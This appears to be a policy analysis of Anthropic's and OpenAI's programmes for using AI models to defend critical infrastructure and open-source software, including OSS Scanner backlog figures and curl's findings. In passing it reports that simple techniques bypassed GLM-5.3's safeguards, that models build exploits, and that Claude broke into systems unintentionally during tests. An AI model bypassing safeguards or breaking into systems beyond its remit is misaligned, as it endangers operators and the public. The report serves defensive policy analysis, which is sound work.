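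That work seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

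Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so outside tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 are useful. Fasano and colleagues quoted CAISI's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Irregular is not entirely independent of Anthropic, because it also provided the environment for Anthropic's cyber tests.

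An open model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits came out about five months after it. Anthropic had predicted in June that many developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and one developer had one sooner. Much of the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide was gone before Anthropic announced the Cyber Mission, though defenders with newer Mythos models still have an advantage.

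Some people thought the alarm was exaggerated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. If other tools can do the same work, Mythos looks less exceptional, but defenders don't have more time, because attackers have more ways to get the same ability.

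Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a better objection. According to Blanco, he observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although people had been able to download it for more than a month. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The US agencies that found AI-generated scripts in August did not name a model. So the lack of known attacks isn't good evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless, but it is a reason not to treat the signatories' prediction as already fulfilled.

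### State hackers inside infrastructure

The best official evidence on footholds concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies published an advisory confirming that the group had broken into American organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The group appeared to have kept access to some of their networks for at least five years.

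The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary spying. They judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself in office networks to move into and disrupt operational technology. They were particularly worried about what it might do during a crisis or war. China has denied involvement, and outsiders can't check all the intelligence behind the judgement. Still, the advisory closely supports Anthropic's claim, including the part about motive.

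Finding more flaws may not solve this problem. Volt Typhoon typically got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls, some of them already publicly known. It then used stolen passwords and software already on the victims' computers, which made it look like an ordinary administrator. Patching a router in time might have kept the group out, but patching it afterwards would not remove an intruder who had a working password. A utility that has already been breached needs someone to search its network for the intruder and change its credentials.

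Volt Typhoon also got into infrastructure without any known help from frontier models. States with enough patience and skill didn't need AI to do it. Anthropic is more plausibly worried that AI will help these states work faster, or let less capable groups get in too.

More recent accounts suggest the threat has continued, but they come from interested parties. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026) wrote that attackers were already operating inside industrial environments and that state-backed groups were mapping how control systems run physical processes. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells industrial security products and is a founding partner of the CIDP.

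Nick Leiserson's *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations* (2026) similarly described attackers positioning themselves to use their access later. Leiserson is president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, but his article appeared on a website run by Claroty, another industrial security company.

The August warning about Siemens controllers is more independent. The agencies thought the attackers were preparing for later disruption but did not say whether a state was responsible. Anthropic's threat reports add little here, because the state-linked groups in them were mostly stealing information. The company would have reason to worry about footholds even if nobody had misused Claude.

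### Defenders' shortages

Water utilities are the clearest example of the shortages Anthropic described. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply with the law on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some had not changed default passwords. One would expect such failures where nobody works on security full time, though they don't prove that the utilities were short of money.

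War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and security, argued that most water utilities and hospital networks lack the funding for security teams and patching systems that could act quickly on Mythos's findings. The joint letter was more hopeful, saying that AI brings specialist skills to more defenders. Both can be right, since a model might explain an obscure controller to a utility's only technician, but that technician would still have to find a safe time to stop the pump.

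The US government has also been cutting CISA, the agency that would normally help. In April 2026, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported that the Trump administration had sharply cut CISA's funding, staffing and resources over the previous year and proposed further cuts. The administration's nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation.

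CISA usually connects technology companies with utilities, and would normally have led efforts to work out how infrastructure operators could use a model like Mythos. At the time, the administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk. Several people Axios approached declined to comment for that reason.

HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* found a similar gap in Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included none of the Sector Risk Management Agencies, the federal bodies legally responsible for the security of particular industries. These agencies are the government's main channels to operators with few resources. The article accepted Anthropic's reasoning that defenders should get strong models before attackers do, but argued that the programme had left out the organisations that could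 reach the operators most in need.

The evidence for shortages is strong, and most of it comes from outside Anthropic. But Anthropic is offering models and engineers, which can make up for only part of what is missing. It can't restore CISA's budget or pay for a second pump so that the town can patch the first.

### From finding flaws to repairing them

Glasswing provides the main evidence that repairs lag behind discovery. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. IAPS also described delays among the organisations that install patches, which were already struggling to keep up, with many systems staying unpatched for months or years. IAPS recommended that policymakers sustain federal repair programmes and push for more secure software.

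In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Martin Lee (2026) wrote for Cisco's Talos research group that AI will keep finding vulnerabilities that are effectively impossible to patch. He recommended close monitoring, devices that block malicious traffic, and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. In the town with the faulty pump controller, a firewall could reject commands from every computer except the one in the control room. The controller would still lack the check, but far fewer people could exploit the flaw.

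Cisco sells such equipment, but the advice agrees with the joint letter, which told organisations to use "compensating controls" when patching would disrupt an essential service.

Joshua Saxe's *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026), published two days before the Cyber Mission's launch, argues that some limits on fixing security bugs will remain however much the models improve. Some bugs are easy to recognise because they would be wrong in almost any program. Others depend on what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what, which nobody ever writes down completely. Modern software also runs across several organisations that don't share their code, so no one can check the whole system without simplifying it dangerously.

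Saxe's argument applies to the pump. To determine that the controller should not accept a new pressure limit from just anyone, a model needs information about who is supposed to set it. Three companies may each be responsible for one part of the system and find nothing wrong with that part: the manufacturer that wrote the controller's code, the contractor that set up the control room, and the company that provides remote access.

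None of this contradicts Anthropic, which claims only that models can help with repairs. The evidence for that is good in ordinary software, most clearly from Firefox, but thinner for industrial equipment. In the water plant experiment, Claude made it much faster to re-create an attack, but the researchers didn't test whether Claude could repair a working plant. Of the five premises, this one has the least direct evidence where the CIDP needs it most.

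### Passwords and exposed equipment

Many attackers don't need a new flaw. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller belonging to the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA thought they had probably exploited poor password security and the device's exposure to the internet. The authority switched to manual operation, and CISA knew of no risk to the town's drinking water. In the Mexican case, Claude also tried passwords rather than looking for an unknown vulnerability in the utility's equipment.

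A longer list of zero-days would not have prevented either attempt. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that success would come from "getting the basics right", and their first practical recommendation was to limit unnecessary access and outside connections. They acknowledged that none of their recommendations were new, only more urgent. The joint letter also listed weak authentication, excessive permissions and badly configured systems alongside software bugs.

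This is a serious objection to any programme that measures success by the number of flaws it finds, but a weaker one to the Cyber Mission as a whole. Anthropic wrote of "weaknesses", which can include default passwords as well as coding errors. According to Johnson, Anthropic had already offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators. Some of that help was for responding to attacks and for red teaming, which often finds poor passwords and exposed devices.

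AI can make such checks cheaper, and Claude's accidental break-ins during tests showed how easily a model can find a weak password. But a utility may have left a controller online because its only technician lives forty miles away and needs to access it at night. Even after a model points out the risk, someone has to pay for a safer arrangement.

Anthropic conceded much of this in the announcement, saying that AI can't fix many of the things that make infrastructure hard to defend. The admission makes its case more credible. The company still has a good argument for helping infrastructure defenders, but it is less certain that better models will make a large difference to them.

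### Redesigning systems to limit damage

Micah Steffenson proposed a different approach in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. He manages research on protecting critical functions at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy laboratory. He wrote that for three decades, attackers have found new methods and defenders have caught up. That worked only while defenders could close each gap in time, and AI may now open gaps faster than they can close them.

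Steffenson thought operators had connected their most important equipment for efficiency, without carefully weighing the risks. Connections save money straight away, while the value of resilience is hard to measure until something goes wrong. He therefore wanted operators to limit what an attacker who broke in could reach or damage.

INL researchers have advocated this for more than a decade, through methods such as Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail and work out exactly how the system delivers them. They then change the design so that nobody can cause the worst failures by digital means. At the pumping station, a mechanical relief valve would prevent the attacker from bursting the main, because it opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the controller has received. The attacker might still be able to stop the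 pump.

Such a valve works even against flaws nobody has found yet, and it works whether the attacker has Mythos, GLM-5.3 or a stolen password. Steffenson did not want to disconnect everything, but he argued that a one-time investment in safer design was becoming more competitive as constant monitoring and response grew more expensive.

But he gave no figures for those costs, and redesigning the country's many different water systems would be slow. A relief valve also wouldn't stop someone from stealing customer records or locking up the billing system. INL has a stake in the argument because it promotes the methods he recommended.

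Steffenson wrote that Project Glasswing "may buy time" but would not change the underlying problem. The same seems true of the Cyber Mission's repair work. Defenders can patch some flaws in months, while redesigning a plant takes much longer, so it makes sense to do both. But operators with small budgets may spend them on patches and have nothing left for redesign, the more lasting fix.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

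Anthropic sells the models it recommends to defenders, and alarm about AI-enabled attacks gives customers a reason to buy those models. Anthropic also has a competitor in the maker of GLM-5.3, the model it warned about, which people can download for free.

ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The trade publication argued that the project tied major companies and infrastructure operators to Anthropic's models for years, which would appeal to investors as the company prepared to go public. This commentary on the programme's effects is not evidence of why Anthropic started it. The effects are plausible, though, because a security team that has built its work around one model won't find it easy to switch.

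Anthropic's potential earnings from the CIDP are hard to judge because, Sabin reported, the company had not said whether partners would get free access to its models or who would pay for the computing. The programme could be an expensive public service, at least at first, if Anthropic pays, but if the partners pay, it is also a sales channel to their customers.

Anthropic's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that infrastructure is in danger. Government agencies documented Volt Typhoon and the poor state of water utilities before the Cyber Mission existed. The NSA's cybersecurity director and CISA's acting director signed the Five Eyes statement on 22 June, ten days after their own government forced Anthropic to suspend its strongest models, so they are unlikely to have signed it to help the company.

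The remedy warrants more caution, because most of the organisations involved recommend something they provide. Anthropic offers models, Dragos and Cisco sell monitoring and network security, and INL promotes its engineering methods. The Five Eyes agencies recommended using AI for defence, but put it after a list of practical steps that began with disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be online.

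## How the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works

Anthropic runs the CIDP through companies that make pump controllers or look after pumping stations, because it does neither itself. It supplies these founding partners with models, engineers and threat research, and the partners work on the systems of their customers, the infrastructure operators.

Industrial firms had been asking for a program like this since the spring. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that OT providers and their industry groups were pressing for access to Mythos Preview. They argued that Project Glasswing had started with large technology and finance companies and left out equipment that hackers often attack. Anthropic let some industrial companies into Glasswing in June, and in October it built the CIDP around such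 firms.

### From Anthropic to the operators

A partner's staff can use Claude themselves, for example to examine an operator's control software, or the partner can build Claude into something it sells to operators. Hitachi described the second approach, saying the programme would combine Claude with products and services for the sector, according to RYT9's Thai-language article *Hitachi จับมือ Anthropic ยกระดับความปลอดภัยทางไซเบอร์ รับมือความเสี่ยงจาก AI*.

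Anthropic had already done something similar in August, when it offered Mythos 5 through its partners' security tools. ThaiCERT listed utilities and hospitals among the users of such tools, which detect threats and help staff respond to attacks. An operator that gets Claude this way may never deal with Anthropic. Its staff don't have to learn to use a model, but they depend on the partner to decide which systems the model is allowed to access.

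Anthropic's engineers know more about Claude than about equipment such as pumps, so they will presumably help partners connect the model to their own tools and learn where its answers are unreliable. This help is probably the hardest part of the programme to expand, because Anthropic can run more copies of a model much faster than it can hire and train people.

Anthropic's threat research is what it learns by investigating misuse of Claude. After the suspected Chinese campaign of 2025, it shared the attackers' traces only with organisations that had agreements with it. The CIDP could get such information to more organisations. If Anthropic shares it with Dragos, Dragos can add it to its monitoring products, and Dragos's customers can benefit without their own agreements with Anthropic.

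Participating companies also contribute expertise to the programme. Constantin reported that Hitachi will join its working groups and share its knowledge of OT. Nozomi Networks said it was bringing more than a decade of industrial security experience to help operators use AI safely. Anthropic needs this expertise and can probably also use it to make Claude more attractive to industrial customers.

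### What the partners can reach

Anthropic described its eleven partners as the consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on.

| Group | Founding partners | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, PwC | Managers, budgets and projects that involve several suppliers |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks | Customers' networks, and records of what happens on them |
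| Equipment makers | Hitachi, Rockwell Automation | Source code, spare devices and the engineers who approve patches |

A consultancy may be the only company that sees a whole system, though it can't patch a controller. A consultant working for the town's utility can get each of the three companies responsible for the pumping station's controls to explain its part, and can persuade the utility's managers to pay for changes.

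Security companies can see which devices are on a network and what commands they receive. Dragos and Nozomi Networks specialise in industrial networks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are better known for protecting office systems, which attackers may use to try to reach the OT, as they did at the Mexican water utility.

Equipment makers can repair flaws most directly. When it joined Project Glasswing, Hitachi (2026) said its cybersecurity centre would use Mythos Preview to find and repair vulnerabilities in the software it builds and maintains for infrastructure, including energy. One such repair can protect many operators. But the CIDP began with only two equipment makers, and Siemens, whose controllers the US agencies warned about in August, was not one of them. A partner that finds a flaw in another manufacturer's product still needs that manufacturer's help.

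The CIDP's founding partners also include no utilities or government agencies. HSToday had criticised Glasswing for a similar omission, because it left out the federal agencies that reach poorly funded operators. A large power company probably already hires several of the CIDP's partners, but a town with one technician may hire none. That town would benefit only if its equipment came from Hitachi or Rockwell, or if someone else paid for the help.

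Such a town could instead apply for Claude Mythos through the CVP, but it would then have to do the partner's work itself.

### A small first group

Johnson quoted Anthropic as saying it would first work with "a small cohort of providers" to learn which methods were effective and practical. This caution makes sense for industrial equipment, because a bad suggestion about a pump can leave a town without water, whereas the damage from one about a website can usually be repaired in a few hours. If several partners build the same mistake into their products, it could reach hundreds of operators before anyone notices.

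A small group also gives Anthropic's engineers time to work closely with each partner. The program can still reach beyond the eleven companies, since each has many customers.

However, Anthropic may learn the wrong lessons if those customers aren't typical. A method that works at a power company with a test laboratory and a night shift may be useless at a small water utility. Starting small also takes time, which the joint letter Anthropic signed in August described as short. Anthropic did not say when it would admit more partners.

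### Repairing the pump controller

The town's pump controller applies a new pressure limit without checking who sent it. Suppose its manufacturer has joined the CIDP and asks Claude to examine the controller's code.

Claude notices the missing check. Finding such flaws is becoming the easy part of the work. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports that AI found vulnerabilities in many kinds of connected devices faster and at lower cost than people could. Claude can also write a short test for an engineer to run on a spare controller, and can search the manufacturer's other products for the same mistake.

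The test confirms that the controller accepts commands from strangers, but the engineer still has to determine who should be allowed to change the limit. Perhaps only the control room needs to, and not the maintenance contractor. The manufacturer also has to find out which towns own the controller. Its sales records will list the original buyers, but may not show which software version each one runs.

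Claude then drafts a patch that requires authentication before the controller accepts a new limit. But the control room's software is too old to authenticate, so the patch would lock out the town's operators along with the attackers. The manufacturer has to get both the controller and the software changed and test them together.

Xage, which sells security products for industrial systems, has summarised official advice from CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. According to this summary, operators often need to test changes offline or coordinate them with the manufacturer. In this case, engineers use spare equipment to check that the patched controller still starts the pump, holds the pressure steady and recovers from a power cut. Claude can suggest tests and compare the results, but it can't reliably predict how the controller will behave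 with twenty-year-old machinery that nobody has described to it.

Once the tests succeed, the manufacturer's engineers approve the patch. In its own products, Anthropic also leaves this decision to people. ThaiCERT reported that qualified experts must review and approve the code changes that Claude Security recommends.

If a security company had found the flaw, approval would take longer because the company would first have to convince the manufacturer. A utility may have no way to install an unapproved patch, and if it does install one, it risks losing the manufacturer's support. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the town must protect the controller by other means until it can afford a new one. Axios reported that the joint letter advised organisations to "raise the security bar" for what they buy. The town could do this by choosing a manufacturer that promises security patches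 for the new controller's expected life.

Next, the utility waits for a maintenance stop, because the patch restarts the controller and the town has only one pump. According to Xage's summary of NIST's guidance, updates may have to wait for planned maintenance, and some sites can't tolerate even a restart. The technician picks a night when people use little water, fills the storage tank, and keeps a copy of the old software in case the new version fails. Claude can estimate from past demand how long the tank will last and draft a checklist, but somebody has to be at the station, ready to run the pump by hand.

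The town is vulnerable throughout, so it should start limiting the danger as soon as the engineer confirms the flaw. CISA advises operators who can't patch immediately to use compensating controls, take equipment off the public internet and make remote access more secure. Besides the firewall that accepts commands only from the control room, the town can set an alarm for any change to the pressure limit and let the contractor connect only by appointment.

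Claude could be especially useful at this stage. It can read the firewall's rules and the network's records, and it may find a connection that everyone has forgotten. A person should check its suggestions before applying them, because a mistaken rule could cut off the control room.

Suppose, using invented figures, that finding and confirming the flaw normally takes four weeks, writing the patch two, testing four and approval six, and that the next suitable maintenance stop is 20 weeks after that. The whole repair takes 36 weeks. If Claude reduces the first two steps to a single week, the repair still takes 31. That saving matters, particularly to a manufacturer with hundreds of flaws to work through, but it would make little difference to the town. A firewall rule that takes effect in the second week would reduce the town's risk much sooner.

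Xage has a reason to emphasise how hard patching is, since its products limit access to equipment that operators can't patch. But Axios also wrote that the devices that help run cargo ships and cell towers are harder to patch than ordinary software.

### Help for state and local governments

Anthropic started its $15 million programme for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June 2026, four months before the CIDP. Hoodline (2026), citing the publication GovTech, reported that participants join in groups and receive weekly technical training. They also get runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for tasks such as scanning. California and Texas were among the first to take part.

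This programme reaches governments directly, so a small government doesn't need to be a customer of Deloitte or Dragos. The maximum for smaller governments is $100,000, at least five times what Anthropic spent on its thousand runs on OpenBSD. Few towns own as much code as OpenBSD contains, and much of the software they depend on belongs to manufacturers who may not let them see the code.

By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic said it had helped more than half of the US states. Johnson reported that the work included scanning and patching code.

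The number of states is a poor measure of how much help reached water and power systems. Each state counts once, whether Anthropic has helped one department or fifty, and much of what a state government runs is office software for taxes, benefits and similar work. Water pumps usually belong to towns, special districts or private companies. Anthropic did not say how many towns or special districts had joined the programme, or how many flaws participants had fixed.

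### Questions left open at the launch

Anthropic had not said whether partners would have to pay for the CIDP's models and computing. Johnson wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both started programmes that provide their technology to businesses and governments for free. But Glasswing participants had to pay once Anthropic's credits ran out, and Johnson's statement doesn't establish whether the CIDP is free.

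Who pays for the computing will affect which operators get help. If partners pay, they will probably pass the cost on to customers, and those with the most money will get help first. If Anthropic pays, partners can afford to examine equipment for customers who bring in little revenue, at least until Anthropic sets a limit.

It was also unclear how partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. They probably won't need a new method, because equipment makers already have test benches and operators already plan maintenance stops. Capacity is the harder problem, because if Claude helps a manufacturer produce ten times as many patches, the manufacturer will need much more bench time, and operators won't want ten times as many interruptions. Manufacturers could combine several fixes into one update, but then none could be released until the slowest was ready. Model plants like the one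 Claude attacked in 2025 could take on some of the testing.

Anthropic did not explain how it would judge whether the CIDP had succeeded. The number of flaws found would be the easiest measure but the least informative. For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws, so VulnCheck could compare the number found with the number fixed. A similar ledger for industrial equipment would be riskier to publish because attackers could use it to find equipment that will stay unpatched for years.

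A better measure would be the share of affected devices that operators had patched or shielded, and how long this took. Partners could report it as a total without naming any product or customer. Partners would have to ask operators what they had done, which is slow, but the programme is meant to teach Anthropic what is practical, and that requires this information anyway.

According to Sabin, Anthropic said that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and helping their customers do the same. Anthropic gave no figures and apparently published no results in the following two months. Its *Security* page lists nothing between the launch of the Cyber Mission and the page's newest item, dated 2 December, but the page is incomplete, since it omits the October expansion of the CVP. Hitachi (2026) and Nozomi Networks announced that they had joined, but neither reported fixing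 a vulnerability.

Two months is too short to expect many finished repairs in equipment that operators patch during planned shutdowns, but it is enough time to state who pays for them.

### OpenAI's programmes for defenders

OpenAI has similar aims but organises its help differently. Its main scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, dates from February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. Like the CVP, it gives trusted defenders advanced cyber models. In May, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 adapted for cybersecurity research, according to SiliconANGLE. Johnson's article links to an earlier CyberScoop report that OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands.

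Hitachi (2026) announced in June that it planned to join Trusted Access, which OpenAI offers in Japan under its Japan Cyber Action Plan to help strengthen the country's critical sectors. Hitachi would explore using OpenAI's models for tasks such as repairing flaws and checking the repairs, with safeguards and human oversight. This work would fall under Daybreak, OpenAI's framework for defensive work. Hitachi would try the models on its own systems first, then apply what it learned to its services for customers.

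| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $154 million announced across four earlier offers; no figure for the CIDP | A reported $1 billion |
| Access | Eleven partners in the CIDP; vetted applicants in the CVP | Trusted defenders |
| Target group | Firms that protect industrial systems, through the CIDP; US state and local governments, through the June programme | Defenders in general, including Japan's critical sectors |

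The $1 billion figure for OpenAI comes from Constantin's article. Anthropic's commitments total $154 million: $100 million in credits for Glasswing, $35 million for open-source developers, $15 million for state and local governments, and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. On these figures, OpenAI has committed more than six times as much. The comparison is rough because a company can combine cash, credits and several years of staff time in one announced sum. Nearly all of Anthropic's money is in credits, which cost the company less than their face value if it normally sells its models at a profit.

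The CIDP is more closely tailored to OT than Trusted Access appears to be. It starts with companies that make or monitor industrial equipment and sends engineers to work with them. OpenAI also has engineers working with Hitachi, but they use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to analyse old software so that customers can move to modern systems, beginning with financial institutions. This could eventually help infrastructure too, since replacing old software removes some flaws that nobody can patch. In June, Anthropic similarly suggested using models to rebuild old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

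Manufacturers can work with both companies. On 8 June, Hitachi announced that it was joining Project Glasswing, and on 17 June it announced its plans for Trusted Access.

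## OSS Scanner and the backlog of unfixed flaws

The manufacturer of the town's pump controller probably wrote only part of its software. For common jobs such as encrypting a connection, manufacturers often use open-source code that thousands of other products also contain. A flaw in that code can affect all of those products, and the people who know best how to fix it may be volunteers who don't know the pump exists.

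Anthropic has published a list of flaws that Claude found in open-source software, and several are in code of this kind. One was in open62541, a free implementation of a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. Another was in wolfSSL, an encryption library common in small devices. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, an attacker could have used the wolfSSL flaw to forge certificates, the digital documents that computers use to prove their identity, and perhaps to make a fake banking site look genuine. If the pump controller relied on wolfSSL, an attacker might have been able to impersonate the control room in the same way. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer still has to add the corrected library to its own software and send the update to customers.

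Volunteers maintain most open-source software, and they were already short of time before Project Glasswing began. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) said that AI agents were flooding maintainers with reports that were vague or described no real error. The reports have become much better since then, but there are many more of them.

### The backlog

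By October 2026, Claude had produced 29,439 candidate flaws in open-source projects, and people had reviewed 6,123, or about 21 per cent. Anthropic described this as six months of work, an average of about 1,020 reviews a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,316 would take another 23 months, even if Claude found nothing new.

Claude did find more. A month later the number of candidates had grown by 8,527, while the number reviewed had grown by only 253. One month may not be typical, but at the earlier pace the backlog now amounted to 31 months of work. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November:

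| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic has the firms start with the flaws that look most serious. The unreviewed ones are probably less important and may be less likely to be real.

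Confirmed flaws were also waiting to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates, though Anthropic said many were real flaws it lacked the capacity to report. Adding reviewers alone would therefore not clear the backlog.

Maintainers have been receiving reports faster than they can fix the flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May and 5,087 in 680 projects by November. About one in eight has been patched. That share somewhat understates the maintainers' progress, because the unreviewed reports include false alarms and some of the real flaws aren't worth fixing. But a patch counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if no one has installed it.

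### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has run fuzzers on important open-source projects since 2016. OSS Scanner uses Claude models, including Mythos, in place of fuzzers.

Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) lists factors the company considers, including whether attackers can reach the software remotely, how many other projects depend on it, and how often its developers update it. New projects and modified copies of existing ones don't usually qualify. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

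A project's core maintainers enrol it through GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code. They supply a contact address and a file that lets Anthropic build the software automatically, and Anthropic checks by hand that they are core maintainers. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that nine projects were enrolled two days after the launch, including the main Bitcoin software.

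Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Claude then scans the code without internet access, a sensible precaution given its break-ins during tests. Later scans look for new flaws and older ones that Claude missed. How often Claude rescans a project depends on demand and on how widely people use the project.

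For each suspected flaw, maintainers get an explanation and a reproducer, a small test that triggers the flaw. When possible, Claude also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and suggests a patch. AI agents cross-check the findings, and Anthropic emails them to the project in a bundle.

Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the service at any time by changing the project's entry on GitHub. If they leave, they go back to receiving only reports under Anthropic's standard process.

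| | Standard process | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Those in which Anthropic chooses to look for flaws | Those whose maintainers enrol |
| First check | One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw and rates its severity | AI agents |
| Findings | Critical and high-severity flaws first | Flaws of every severity, and sometimes ordinary bugs |
| Deadline before publication | 90 days, falling to 30 or 45 in 2027 | None, unless a person later confirms the flaw |

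The two routes partly overlap. Anthropic was already sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them, and it may later have someone check a flaw that OSS Scanner found. If so, the 90 days may begin when Anthropic tells the maintainers that it has confirmed the flaw.

### How accurate the reports are

Before the launch, Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, drawn from 48 projects. Claude had rated every finding high or critical. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for an ordinary disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was false.

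That is a very good result, but 97 findings is a small sample, about two per project. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the true share of false reports could be as high as about 6 per cent. The testers were also the people who normally check findings for Anthropic. Cornelißen pointed out that the check did not cover medium- and low-severity findings, which can take up much of a maintainer's time.

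Some maintainers were impressed by the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Claude's unreviewed reports were now "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly liked reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those immediately. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that of 74 reports, "all but two were valid, and five became CVEs" (catalogued vulnerabilities).

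Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also praised the scanner at its launch, saying it had found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities of the last few years. The curl project then enrolled, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) published the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all low severity, and 36 were "just bugs", faults with no real security consequence. Three weren't bugs. In the remaining one, Claude had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

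Of Claude's 45 findings, 41 (91 per cent) were therefore real flaws, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities. Cornelißen reported that Anthropic expects more than 90 per cent of the scanner's findings to be correct. Curl's results meet that expectation only if ordinary bugs count as correct findings.

WolfSSL's results look similar on closer inspection. Nearly all of its reports were valid, but only five of the 74, or 7 per cent, led to a CVE. The comparison is rough because one CVE can cover several flaws and maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without requesting a CVE. Still, a maintainer who enrols should probably expect mostly real but minor problems.

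Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities. Eighty per cent of Anthropic's reports were just bugs, compared with about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is because curl recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

The curl results don't contradict the pilot, whose testers looked only at findings that Claude considered serious. Claude found nothing serious in curl this time, perhaps because earlier scans and other researchers had already found the worst flaws. Severity ratings are a weakness in both cases, though. Anthropic has acknowledged that the scanner can overstate severity and misunderstand a project's threat model (the attacks the software is supposed to withstand).

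A good threat model seems to help with scanning. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, reported in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* that scanning against a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one. The threat model also let maintainers leave out findings it did not cover. OSS Scanner lets maintainers give similar guidance, but someone has to write it first.

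### Who does the checking

Cornelißen mainly objected that OSS Scanner doesn't remove the shortage of reviewers. Anthropic can't check all of its models' findings, so it passes the checking on to the people, many of them unpaid, who also have to write the fixes.

In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers almost 5,000 unreviewed findings, but a month later it counted only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings were duplicates of its own other findings, and that it had withdrawn some others. Maintainers had presumably spent time on at least some of these. An outside firm might have noticed the duplicates before the maintainers did.

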